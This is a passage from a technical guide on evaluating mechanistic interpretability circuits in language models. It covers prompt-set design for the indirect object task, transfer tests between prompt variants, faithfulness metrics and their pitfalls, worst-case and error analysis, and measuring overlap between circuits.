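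### A ladder of prompt sets

Once the scope is clear, the researcher can choose prompts that cover it. The prompt sets below are ordered from the most controlled to the most natural. All the sentences are invented.

| Prompt set | Example |
|---|---|
| One template | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| Many templates with held-out words | After Paul and Anna spent some time at the museum, Paul offered a ticket to |
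| Variants in syntax, length or subject matter | At the court that John and Mary went to, John gave a contract to |
| A template with filler sentences | The windows faced the harbour. It had rained all week. When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| Paraphrases written by a person or a model | John and Mary reached the store hot and tired, and after a short wait at the counter John handed a drink to |
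| Corpus passages that contain the pattern | Mary had come up from Leeds with John the night before. Only one store was open, and by the time they found it they were both hungry. John bought bread and two bottles of water and passed one to |
| An unfiltered corpus sample | The store closes at six on Sundays, and parking is free after |

It is best to move from templates to natural text in small steps. If a circuit works on one template and fails on a corpus passage, the two differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure.

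A single template holds everything constant except the words in the slots, and it takes almost no effort to write. But the constant parts are a confound. In the example, the right answer is always the fourth token, so a model that copied the fourth token would get every prompt right. Swapping the two names in half the prompts removes this shortcut, but others may remain. A single template may also suit only one model. Haklay and colleagues used the template "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to continue with a later year. GPT-2 small was right on 100% of the prompts and Llama-3-8B on none. Llama splits a year into three digits and one digit, so it had presumably never seen a two-digit token followed by the other half of a year.

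**Many templates with held-out words.** This set controls for the effects of particular words and frames. The benchmark MIB shows how to build one. For the indirect object task, Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some came from the original dataset, and ChatGPT generated others, which the researchers checked by hand. They divided the templates and words into four groups with no overlap:

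- a training set for finding circuits
- a validation set for tuning the method
- a public test set
- a private test set, which users never see and so can't tune their methods to

A circuit that depends on a particular name or frame should do worse on the test sets. Mueller and colleagues placed each name after "I am" and found that it was a single token in all their models. They also fixed in advance eight counterfactual prompts for each original prompt, so that everyone comparing methods on the benchmark uses the same contrasts.

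Most of the work is in writing and checking the word lists. Filling slots at random also produces odd scenes, such as a man offering someone a nail at a car dealership. The test sets use new words but keep the structure of Wang and colleagues' prompts.

**Variants in syntax, length or subject matter** show which features of the wording matter, but someone has to write each one and check that it still poses the same task. A change of syntax usually also changes the number of tokens and the distance between the names, so the researcher needs a control prompt that matches the length without the new syntax. The example in the table changes both syntax and subject matter, but a real test would change them separately.

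Some variants remove the cue that the hypothesis relies on. In "John and Mary went to the store, and he gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, so the three-step algorithm cannot choose between the two names. If the model still answers "Mary", it must use another method on this prompt. That result would limit the scope of the hypothesis without refuting it for sentences that repeat a name.

A program can easily add filler sentences without changing the target sentence. Filler before the target sentence moves every name to a later position but keeps the distances between them. Filler between the two mentions of John also increases those distances, so it is worth testing the two placements separately. The filler's content is a confound, because a name or a "she" in it gives the model another candidate, and a run of unrelated sentences is itself unusual text. Using several fillers makes it easier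 to tell the effect of length from the effect of content.

A paraphrase changes the template's wording but keeps the situation it describes. Writing paraphrases by hand is slow. A language model is faster but introduces its own stylistic patterns, so someone still has to check the results. More natural wording can also change the right answer. After "John handed a drink to", a writer might well continue with "her" or "the cashier", so a lower score for "Mary" may mean only that a name is no longer the expected continuation. Using the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" partly avoids this problem, but the researcher should also record the combined probability of the two names.

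**Corpus passages that contain the pattern** use wording chosen by other people, so the researcher controls only the pattern. The researcher has to search for passages, label the names by hand and construct counterfactuals. The search adds a confound because it finds the passages that look most like the search rule. A search for two names followed by "gave" and "to", for instance, would miss the example in the table. If a passage is about real people, the model may know facts about them. It may also have memorised the passage from its training data.

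Most of the text in **an unfiltered corpus sample** has no indirect object to identify, so the researcher instead asks when the heads in the circuit affect the prediction at all, and what they are doing then. This is the prompt set that can reveal the problem Olah met with arithmetic. It also takes the most computation and reading. Averages over the whole sample can hide the original task, because the pattern may occur in only a tiny fraction of the text.

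The scope of the claim determines which test prompts the researcher needs. For a claim about sentences with one repeated name, variants and filler are enough. A claim about how GPT-2 small chooses names in ordinary writing must also be tested on corpus passages, and a claim that certain heads are "for" choosing names requires the unfiltered sample as well.

### Matching tokens across different sentences

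When prompts vary in length, their token positions don't line up. Haklay and colleagues match tokens across such prompts using a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans of consecutive tokens. The table adapts their schema to two of the sentences above.

| Span | Shorter sentence | Longer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | After |
| Subject, first mention | John | Paul |
| Connector | and | and |
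| Indirect object | Mary | Anna |
| Verb | went | spent |
| Rest of the clause | to the store, | some time at the museum, |
| Subject, second mention | John | Paul |
| Action | gave a drink | offered a ticket |
| Final word | to | to |

The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the importance of each connection between components at every token position in every prompt.
2. Add up the scores of the connections that link the same two spans, and average these sums over the prompts.
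3. Build the circuit from the highest-scoring connections, treating each span as a single position.
4. To measure faithfulness on a prompt, map each chosen connection back to all the tokens in its spans and ablate the rest.

Ignoring positions is simpler but distorts the results, because a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total score near zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for the indirect object task twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once ignoring the signs. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for rankings that used the same method on different samples of prompts.

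The spans must occur in the same order in every prompt. If John gives the drink in both cases, sentences that begin "When Mary and John" therefore need a separate schema from those that begin "When John and Mary". A single schema could cover both by putting the two names into one span, but it would then mix the signals from the two names.

Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them. It did better when they told it which tokens most affected the studied model's output. For the task about years, it then split the starting year into two pairs of digits, as human researchers had done. Without that information, it put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits were less faithful. The choice of spans is a hypothesis about where in the prompt the model's computation happens, and a poor choice can make a real circuit seem unfaithful.

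All the prompts in these experiments still came from templates. In a corpus passage, the names can appear in any order and any number of times, so a complete schema may not exist. Researchers can more practically label only the tokens that the hypothesis refers to, such as each mention of the two people and the final token, and leave the rest unaligned. Wang and colleagues' circuit needed only five such positions.

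### Building a counterfactual for natural text

Some passages can be edited by changing a single word. In the corpus example above, changing "John bought bread" to "Mary bought bread" makes "John" the right answer, and nothing else has to change. If the passage had said "He had the money, so John bought bread", the pronoun would have to change too. Each additional edit adds another difference between the prompts, and patching cannot separate its effect from that of the intended edit.

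Mueller and colleagues had this problem with ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The questions have no common template, so the researchers couldn't swap a word in each one by rule, as they had with simpler questions about the colours of objects. They changed only the format, by moving the right answer to another position or replacing the letters A to D with other symbols. Patching with these pairs can locate where a model selects the symbol for its answer, but not where it retrieves the fact that tigers get their stripes from their parents, because both prompts depend on the same fact.

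Even a change of format can lower accuracy. On the easier ARC questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B was right 73% of the time when the answer options had their usual letters and 26% when the letters were chosen at random, which is close to chance with four options. A patch from a random-letter prompt therefore often inserts activations from a run in which the model failed, so the researcher should check accuracy on the counterfactual prompts as well as the originals.

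Sometimes a prompt can be edited in several ways, each of which isolates a different part of the process. Haklay and colleagues studied sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", in which "she" refers to the doctor but a stereotype suggests the nurse. Changing either the pronoun or the professions would reveal only part of how the model resolves the pronoun, so they replaced activations with averages over 16 sentences of all the relevant types. Averages can also be used for natural passages with no clean edit, but they lack the precise contrast that makes patching informative.

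### The effect of keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard the prompts that a model gets wrong, since a failed attempt may not show how the model performs the task. This biases the sample towards whichever mechanism succeeds more often. Suppose a model uses mechanism A on half the prompts, with 90% accuracy, and mechanism B on the other half, with 50% accuracy. Filtering 100 prompts leaves 45 where the model used A and 25 where it used B, which raises A's share from 50% to 64%.

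The definition of a correct answer also affects which prompts are kept. Haklay and colleagues kept only the indirect object prompts that each model completed correctly. For sentences that name the indirect object first, GPT-2 small completed 92.5% correctly and Llama-3-8B completed 71.7%, so the filter removed more than a quarter of the larger model's prompts. Mueller and colleagues report 71% for Llama-3.1 8B when the right name had to be the most probable next token. When they compared only the candidate names, the same model was right every time. On the prompts that failed the stricter test, the model evidently gave some other word a higher probability than either name, so those failures don't mean that it mixed up the two names.

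The filter usually removes more prompts when they are harder or more varied, so a circuit may seem to work equally well on two prompt sets only because the filter removed the difficult cases from one of them. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the share of prompts removed from each set and repeating the main measurement on all the prompts. They can use the logit difference for the repeated measurement because it is defined even when the model's first choice is wrong.

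### Natural text from a single source

Choosing natural text doesn't by itself make a test broad. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with an earlier language model from Google. They took the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces to represent a whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. For a given neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a corpus that gave it the highest values. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three corpora:

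| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They described a historical event and began with a date |
| Online novels | A character took an object out of a pocket or bag |

The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have had a consistent explanation that the others contradicted.

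The annotators did not know whether they were looking at top sentences or randomly chosen ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. A shared theme among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

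Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to the corpora. Sentences from each source occupy largely separate regions of the space of BERT's vectors, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The highest values therefore tend to come from a different cluster of related sentences in each corpus. Some patterns held more widely. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value for 23% to 30% of the pairs of words and neurons within any one corpus, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four.

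The study looked at which sentences produce high values and did not intervene in the model, so it doesn't show that a circuit would change from one corpus to another. But it is a reason to draw natural prompts from several sources, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and to report results for each source before pooling them. For the indirect object task, the sources could be novels, news reports and forum posts, which introduce people and refer back to them in different ways.

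## Testing whether a circuit transfers between prompt formats

A transfer test evaluates a circuit on a different prompt variant from the one researchers used to find it. The test takes little work because researchers already have the circuit and can still generate the new prompts from templates. It can show that a hypothesis is too narrow before anyone attempts the harder step of testing it on natural text.

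### The procedure

Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were indirect object identification, entity binding (here, recalling which object is in which box), addition, and continuing a repeated sequence of names. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write variants of the task, and compare only variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people in the sentence. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it.
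2. Find a circuit on each variant. They estimated how much each connection between components affects the output on each prompt, averaged the estimates over the prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections.
3. Score both circuits on the test prompts of the same variant. If Ci and Cj are the circuits found on variants i and j, Dj is the test set of variant j, and f is faithfulness, the shortfall of the circuit from variant i is f(Cj, Dj) − f(Ci, Dj).
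4. Estimate a noise floor for each variant, which is the difference that the choice of test prompts alone can produce. To do this, draw two random samples from the test set, with replacement, and record the difference between the scores of the variant's own circuit on them. Repeat this 2,000 times. The floor is the value that 95% of the differences do not exceed.
5. Count a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. Then repeat the comparison in the other direction.

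In one set of variants, Rai and colleagues listed eight objects in eight boxes and changed only which box the prompt asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on the same questions.

A circuit's drop from its own variant to another compares scores on two different test sets, and one set may be harder for every circuit. The shortfall avoids this problem because both scores come from the same prompts. The first-box circuit scored 0.80 on its own test prompts, so its drop was 0.53. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 for this score, but the full results show that 0.93 belongs to the eighth-box circuit.)

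The noise floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056. Rai and colleagues excluded one other pair because its floor was about 1.2, higher than any shortfall could have been. The floor was this high because the faithfulness formula divides by the difference between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, which was close to zero on one variant.

A variant also has to pose the same task, which is easy to get wrong. For example, one variant changes "John gave a drink to" into "John was given a drink by". The right answer is still "Mary", but Mary now gives the drink instead of receiving it. A circuit that transfers to this variant may pick out the other person in the sentence regardless of their role.

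### How often circuits transferred

The test covered 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals are weak evidence of how often circuits transfer in general. Results also differed by task. Every circuit for repeated sequences transferred, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for indirect objects transferred in both directions.

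The seven pairs that transferred neither way are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. In each of the three models, one of these pairs compared prompts containing names with prompts containing the letter labels "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on the name prompts, where the name circuit scored 0.73. The three binding pairs all involved the last box in the list. Some of these failures are narrow. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the eighth-box circuit fell short by 0.059 on questions about the fourth box, just above the floor of 0.053.

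Transfer between two prompt variants may work in only one direction for several reasons. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Rai and colleagues found a circuit on sentences with three people, two of whom give something to the third. It scored 0.98 on sentences with two people, but the two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. We would expect this if the harder prompts require everything the easier ones do and more. Alternatively, the two mechanisms may only partly overlap, and the shared part may be enough for one variant but not the other. Faithfulness scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

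The result can also depend on how well the circuit search worked. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with an added sentence scored only 0.56 on those prompts, whereas a circuit found on plain prompts that name the subject first scored 0.89 on the prompts with the added sentence. When a variant's own circuit scores this poorly, a circuit from another variant can pass the test by matching it, without explaining the behaviour well.

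The pass-or-fail criterion has other limits. It treats small and large shortfalls alike, so two of the five pairs count as one-way on addition prompts even though no shortfall there was greater than 0.03. It also has no upper limit. A circuit found on lists of eight objects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed with a score of 1.98 on lists of two, although it was far from reproducing the full model. The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of the 600 prompts used to find the circuit. Researchers should publish the scores in both directions along with the pass-or-fail result, and ideally repeat the search on fresh prompts.

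### What pooling prompts conceals

One might try to avoid transfer problems by finding a circuit on a mixture of formats from the start. Rai and colleagues tested this with two tasks that need different circuits. They gave the search 300 addition prompts and 300 binding prompts and compared the result with circuits found on either task alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
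|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. 98% of the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so the search had mostly combined them. A researcher who saw only the bottom row could easily miss this and conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

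This happens because the search averages each connection's importance over all the prompts. A connection with an importance of 0.8 on addition and 0 on binding has an average of 0.4, which may still put it in the top 5%. A connection that matters only for binding can be included in the same way. The resulting circuit contains both sets of connections, each used for only one kind of prompt.

With a cruder way of estimating importance, the effect appeared in only seven of nine combinations of model and task pair. In one of the two exceptions, the circuit from mixed addition and binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. Still, because the effect can occur, high faithfulness on a varied prompt set does not show that the model handles all the prompts in the same way, although this is a common inference.

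### Grouping prompts before the search

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to group the prompts by the connections that matter for each one, and only then look for circuits:

1. Estimate the importance of every connection for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that together hold 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar marks.
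4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

The method grouped prompts from mixtures of different tasks without access to the task labels. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task.

Within a task, the results were weaker. Rai and colleagues first tested the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. All the indirect object prompts, and 87% to 99% of the binding prompts, fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the groups' circuits clearly explained different sets of prompts in only four of the seven pairs, and random grouping also produced some division in two pairs. For the other pairs of variants, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because automatic selection typically split sets of two or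 three variants into ten groups.

Researchers can therefore use the groups to form hypotheses about where a second mechanism might be. The groups are most useful when nobody knows in advance which feature of the prompts matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used a similar approach for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It identified a circuit for every prompt and found that the templates fell into two clearly separated groups. It also suggests that the more closely the circuits of different templates agree, the more confident a researcher can be in the effect of altering the circuit.

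### When a circuit outperforms the model

An early transfer test on GPT-2 small produced a stranger result than failure. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm has no answer when both names are repeated, and they had tried such prompts on the full model but not on the circuit alone. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both, using 200 prompts for each format:

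| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| The same, with "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| The same, with both "Mary was happy" and "Mary sat on a bench" inserted there | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted. As "Mary" occurs more often, the full model's preference for the right answer weakens, as one would expect if the model tends to discard repeated names. The circuit's preference stays strong, and it is stronger than the full model's on the prompts where the hypothesis predicts that the circuit should fail.

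Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the test isolates the circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of heads at particular positions. It includes the heads that detect repetition only at the second mention of the subject, because nothing else is repeated in the original templates and the other positions had little effect there. To test the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. In the prompt with two mentions of each name, this has the following consequences:

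1. In the full model, the second "Mary" and the second "John" both produce a signal that the name has occurred before.
2. Both signals reach the S-inhibition heads, which lower the attention that later heads pay to a name. One of them, head 8.6, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", so it gives little help in choosing between them.
3. In the test, average activations replace the signal from the second "Mary", because the circuit does not include that position. The signal from the second "John" remains.
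4. Head 8.6 now attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads mainly suppress "John".
5. The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. To build the test, a researcher has to mark which of the two repeated names is the subject. This information separates the right answer from the wrong one on these prompts, and the ablation gives it to the circuit, but not to the full model, by removing the competing signal. The effect cannot appear in the original format because only one name is repeated there, so there is no competing signal to remove.

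A faithfulness score above 1 is therefore a warning, because a score of 1.285 is as far from perfect reproduction of the model as 0.715. A score above 1 means that the ablation removed something that makes the full model less sure of the right answer. This may be a component that works against the answer, such as a negative name mover head, or information that makes the task difficult. In both cases, the circuit leaves out part of what determines the model's behaviour. A researcher who accepts any circuit that scores at least 0.8, a common target, would accept the one that scores 2.586.

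Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. For the prompts with two mentions of "Mary", they added ten connections that carry the repetition signal from the second mention. This lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621 and brought its faithfulness to 0.77. For the prompts with three mentions, they added ten more that carry the signal from the third, and faithfulness fell from 2.586 to about 0.79. Both circuits are better explanations with the added connections because they match the model more closely, even though they perform worse on the task.

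Nainani and colleagues also repeated the original search on the new formats. They recovered all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit, and found no need for additional heads. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is a fair description of the heads, which seem to do the same jobs in every format. It describes the algorithm less well, because the algorithm still cannot solve these prompts. The original circuit was also unfaithful until they added the missing connections.

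It is only partly clear how the full model chooses. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. An earlier head, 2.2, favours whichever name comes first in the sentence, and both the model and the repaired circuit do better when that name is the indirect object. The repaired circuits still fail to reproduce about a fifth of the model's logit difference.

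### Averages that conceal failures

A transfer test relies on faithfulness scores, which are usually averages over many prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, broke down the 87% score that Wang and colleagues had reported for the indirect object circuit. The original prompt set combines two formats, one that names the subject first ("When John and Mary") and one that names the indirect object first ("When Mary and John"). When the formats are separated, the circuit scores systematically higher on subject-first prompts. Rai and colleagues' results show a similar gap in GPT-2 small. Their circuit for both orders together scored 0.73 on the mixture, but 0.76 on subject-first prompts and 0.40 on indirect-object-first prompts.

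The score also depends on how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit has 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's average, which gives 2.5/2.5, a perfect score of 1. Averaging the two ratios instead gives (0.5 + 3)/2, or 1.75. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt, because the errors cancel.

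Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, but the ratio for a prompt can be enormous when the model's logit difference on it is close to zero. In their data, the ratio exceeded 10,000% for some prompts, and few prompts had a ratio close to 100%. A plot of the scores for all prompts is more informative than either average.

Miller and colleagues also found that the test did not match the circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads, which left in place some connections that are not part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the circuit's average score was close to 150%, which by the reasoning above is worse than 87%.

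#### Worst cases

A circuit's average score can also be high because its failures are rare. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from its model's. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign to every possible next token and is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For each of three published circuits, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts, which supplied the replacement activations, for a million pairs.

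| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next argument in a computer program's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect object circuit often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider it plausible that normally inactive parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts, but they did not identify those parts. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst cases had the same counterfactual prompt, and the circuit tended to output an argument from that prompt instead of one from the original prompt.

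The circuit for years performed much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable answer was the same as the model's. Its failures occurred when the original prompt had a late starting year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the counterfactual prompt had 01, which allows almost any.

This test is severe because the counterfactual prompts could change the object and the place as well as the names, whereas the original studies changed less. The divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit can score badly while still giving the right name a higher probability than the other name. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that a circuit's account of the choice between the two names is wrong, but it does show which prompts to examine.

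Finding rare failures requires many prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, using the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a proportionally tighter margin, the number rises to 31,236. A test set of 200 prompts, as in the transfer tests described earlier, is enough to estimate an average but gives little information about failures that occur once in a thousand prompts.

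#### Prompts that the model gets wrong

The model's mistakes are another group of rare cases. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce them. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. The researchers measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the prompts that the model got right and those it got wrong.

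When average activations replaced those outside the circuit, the original circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there were only two candidate names, it answered the rest of those prompts correctly. The model got less than 1% of prompts wrong, so the original circuit still matched its answer on almost 99% of prompts overall.

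A circuit may match a model's errors less often than its correct answers because errors tend to be close decisions, and a small disturbance can reverse a close decision whether it is right or wrong. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. This removed the gap on some multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the closely decided ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. For indirect objects, however, a gap remained in every configuration they tested.

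A circuit can miss many of a model's errors even when errors are common in the data used to find it. Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the science questions used to find one set of circuits. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

To find out what the original indirect object circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues added heads at particular positions until it reproduced more of the model's errors. They then tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same size reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Raising the score of the subject's name enough to cause the same loss of correct answers reproduced 20.4%, so the added heads do more than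 make the circuit wrong more often.

Some of those heads carry information about the object being given. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information, in those heads alone, with what they would have carried if the prompt had said "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit had newly reproduced. When the researchers held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, which shows that much of the effect passed through those heads.

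The worst-case search and the study of errors both suggest that the object matters, although the three-step algorithm gives it no role and most people who wrote templates for it would have treated the object as filler. For the indirect-object task, the obvious next variant changes only the object. The prompt set in which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the romantic cases had just eight different objects. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for correct and incorrect answers, with the number of prompts in each group, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the model.

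## Telling a different mechanism from a different-looking circuit

A transfer test compares what two circuits can do. Researchers also compare the parts that circuits contain, and often treat a difference in parts as a difference in mechanism. This can be a mistake, because a model may have several routes for the same information, and a search may keep different routes on different prompt sets. Two circuits can also contain the same attention heads but differ in mechanism, because those heads carry different information in each.

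### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. For example, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. One has 1,158 connections, the other has 1,289, and they share 96. Together they contain 1,158 + 1,289 − 96 = 2,351 distinct connections, so the index is 96/2,351, or 0.041. Yet with either circuit alone, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on every test prompt.

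The index depends on the sizes of the circuits. If a circuit of 100 connections lies entirely within one of 400, the index is only 0.25. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore also reports the overlap divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which would be 1 here. Some overlap also arises by chance. GPT-2 has roughly 32,500 connections in Chen and colleagues' scheme, so two random sets of the sizes above would share about 46, giving an index of about 0.02.

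Measured overlap also depends on whether heads or connections are compared, because two circuits can have the same heads but few of the same connections. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) measured overlap as the share of common components, but cautioned that an exact figure was hard to justify because there was no well-defined rule for which components belong in a circuit.

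### One circuit for every prompt

Most circuit searches average over many prompts. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching or counterfactual prompts:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
2. Take a head that attends from one token to another. Split the residual stream at these tokens into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution into the separate directions that the head's attention calculation reads.
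3. Remove the most influential pieces one by one until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

The researchers applied this to indirect object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, keeping the prompts that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of pairs, each consisting of a connection and the direction it used. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible connections in this scheme and 64 directions for each, which makes 658,944 possible pairs. Because each pair includes a direction, two circuits with identical connections can have a Jaccard index of 0 if no connection uses the same direction in both. The researchers used one minus the index as the distance between two circuits, and grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging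 the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording.

The researchers then compared a representative circuit from each of GPT-2's two clusters. The circuits shared many signals, but head 9.9, a name mover head, received very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature the researchers call "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to the name with the matching feature. This can't work when the indirect object comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In that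 case, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel and repeated structures.

The evidence for the clusters is stronger than the evidence for what the signals mean. A language model described each signal from examples of text that activate it, and the researchers call these interpretations suggestive. They did not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. They also did not test whether the circuit from one cluster works on the other cluster's prompts, so the clustering shows that the signals differ systematically but not how much that difference affects the answer.

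### Changing only how common the tokens are

Circuits can differ systematically and still do nearly the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and prompt format fixed and varied only token frequency. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and the same five random words again. The model has to continue with the target.

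Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the training text of the Pythia models and drew the words from four frequency bands. Each band had 703 lowercase words, and the distribution of word lengths was the same in every band. A fifth set mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. They extracted a circuit three times for each word set in each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits in total.

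Their search tests the connections one at a time. It replaces the activation a connection carries with the one from a prompt in which the five words don't recur, and removes the connection if this changes the output by less than a threshold.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. To test whether it mattered, Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections present in all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

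| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gain on the same band | Accuracy gain on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
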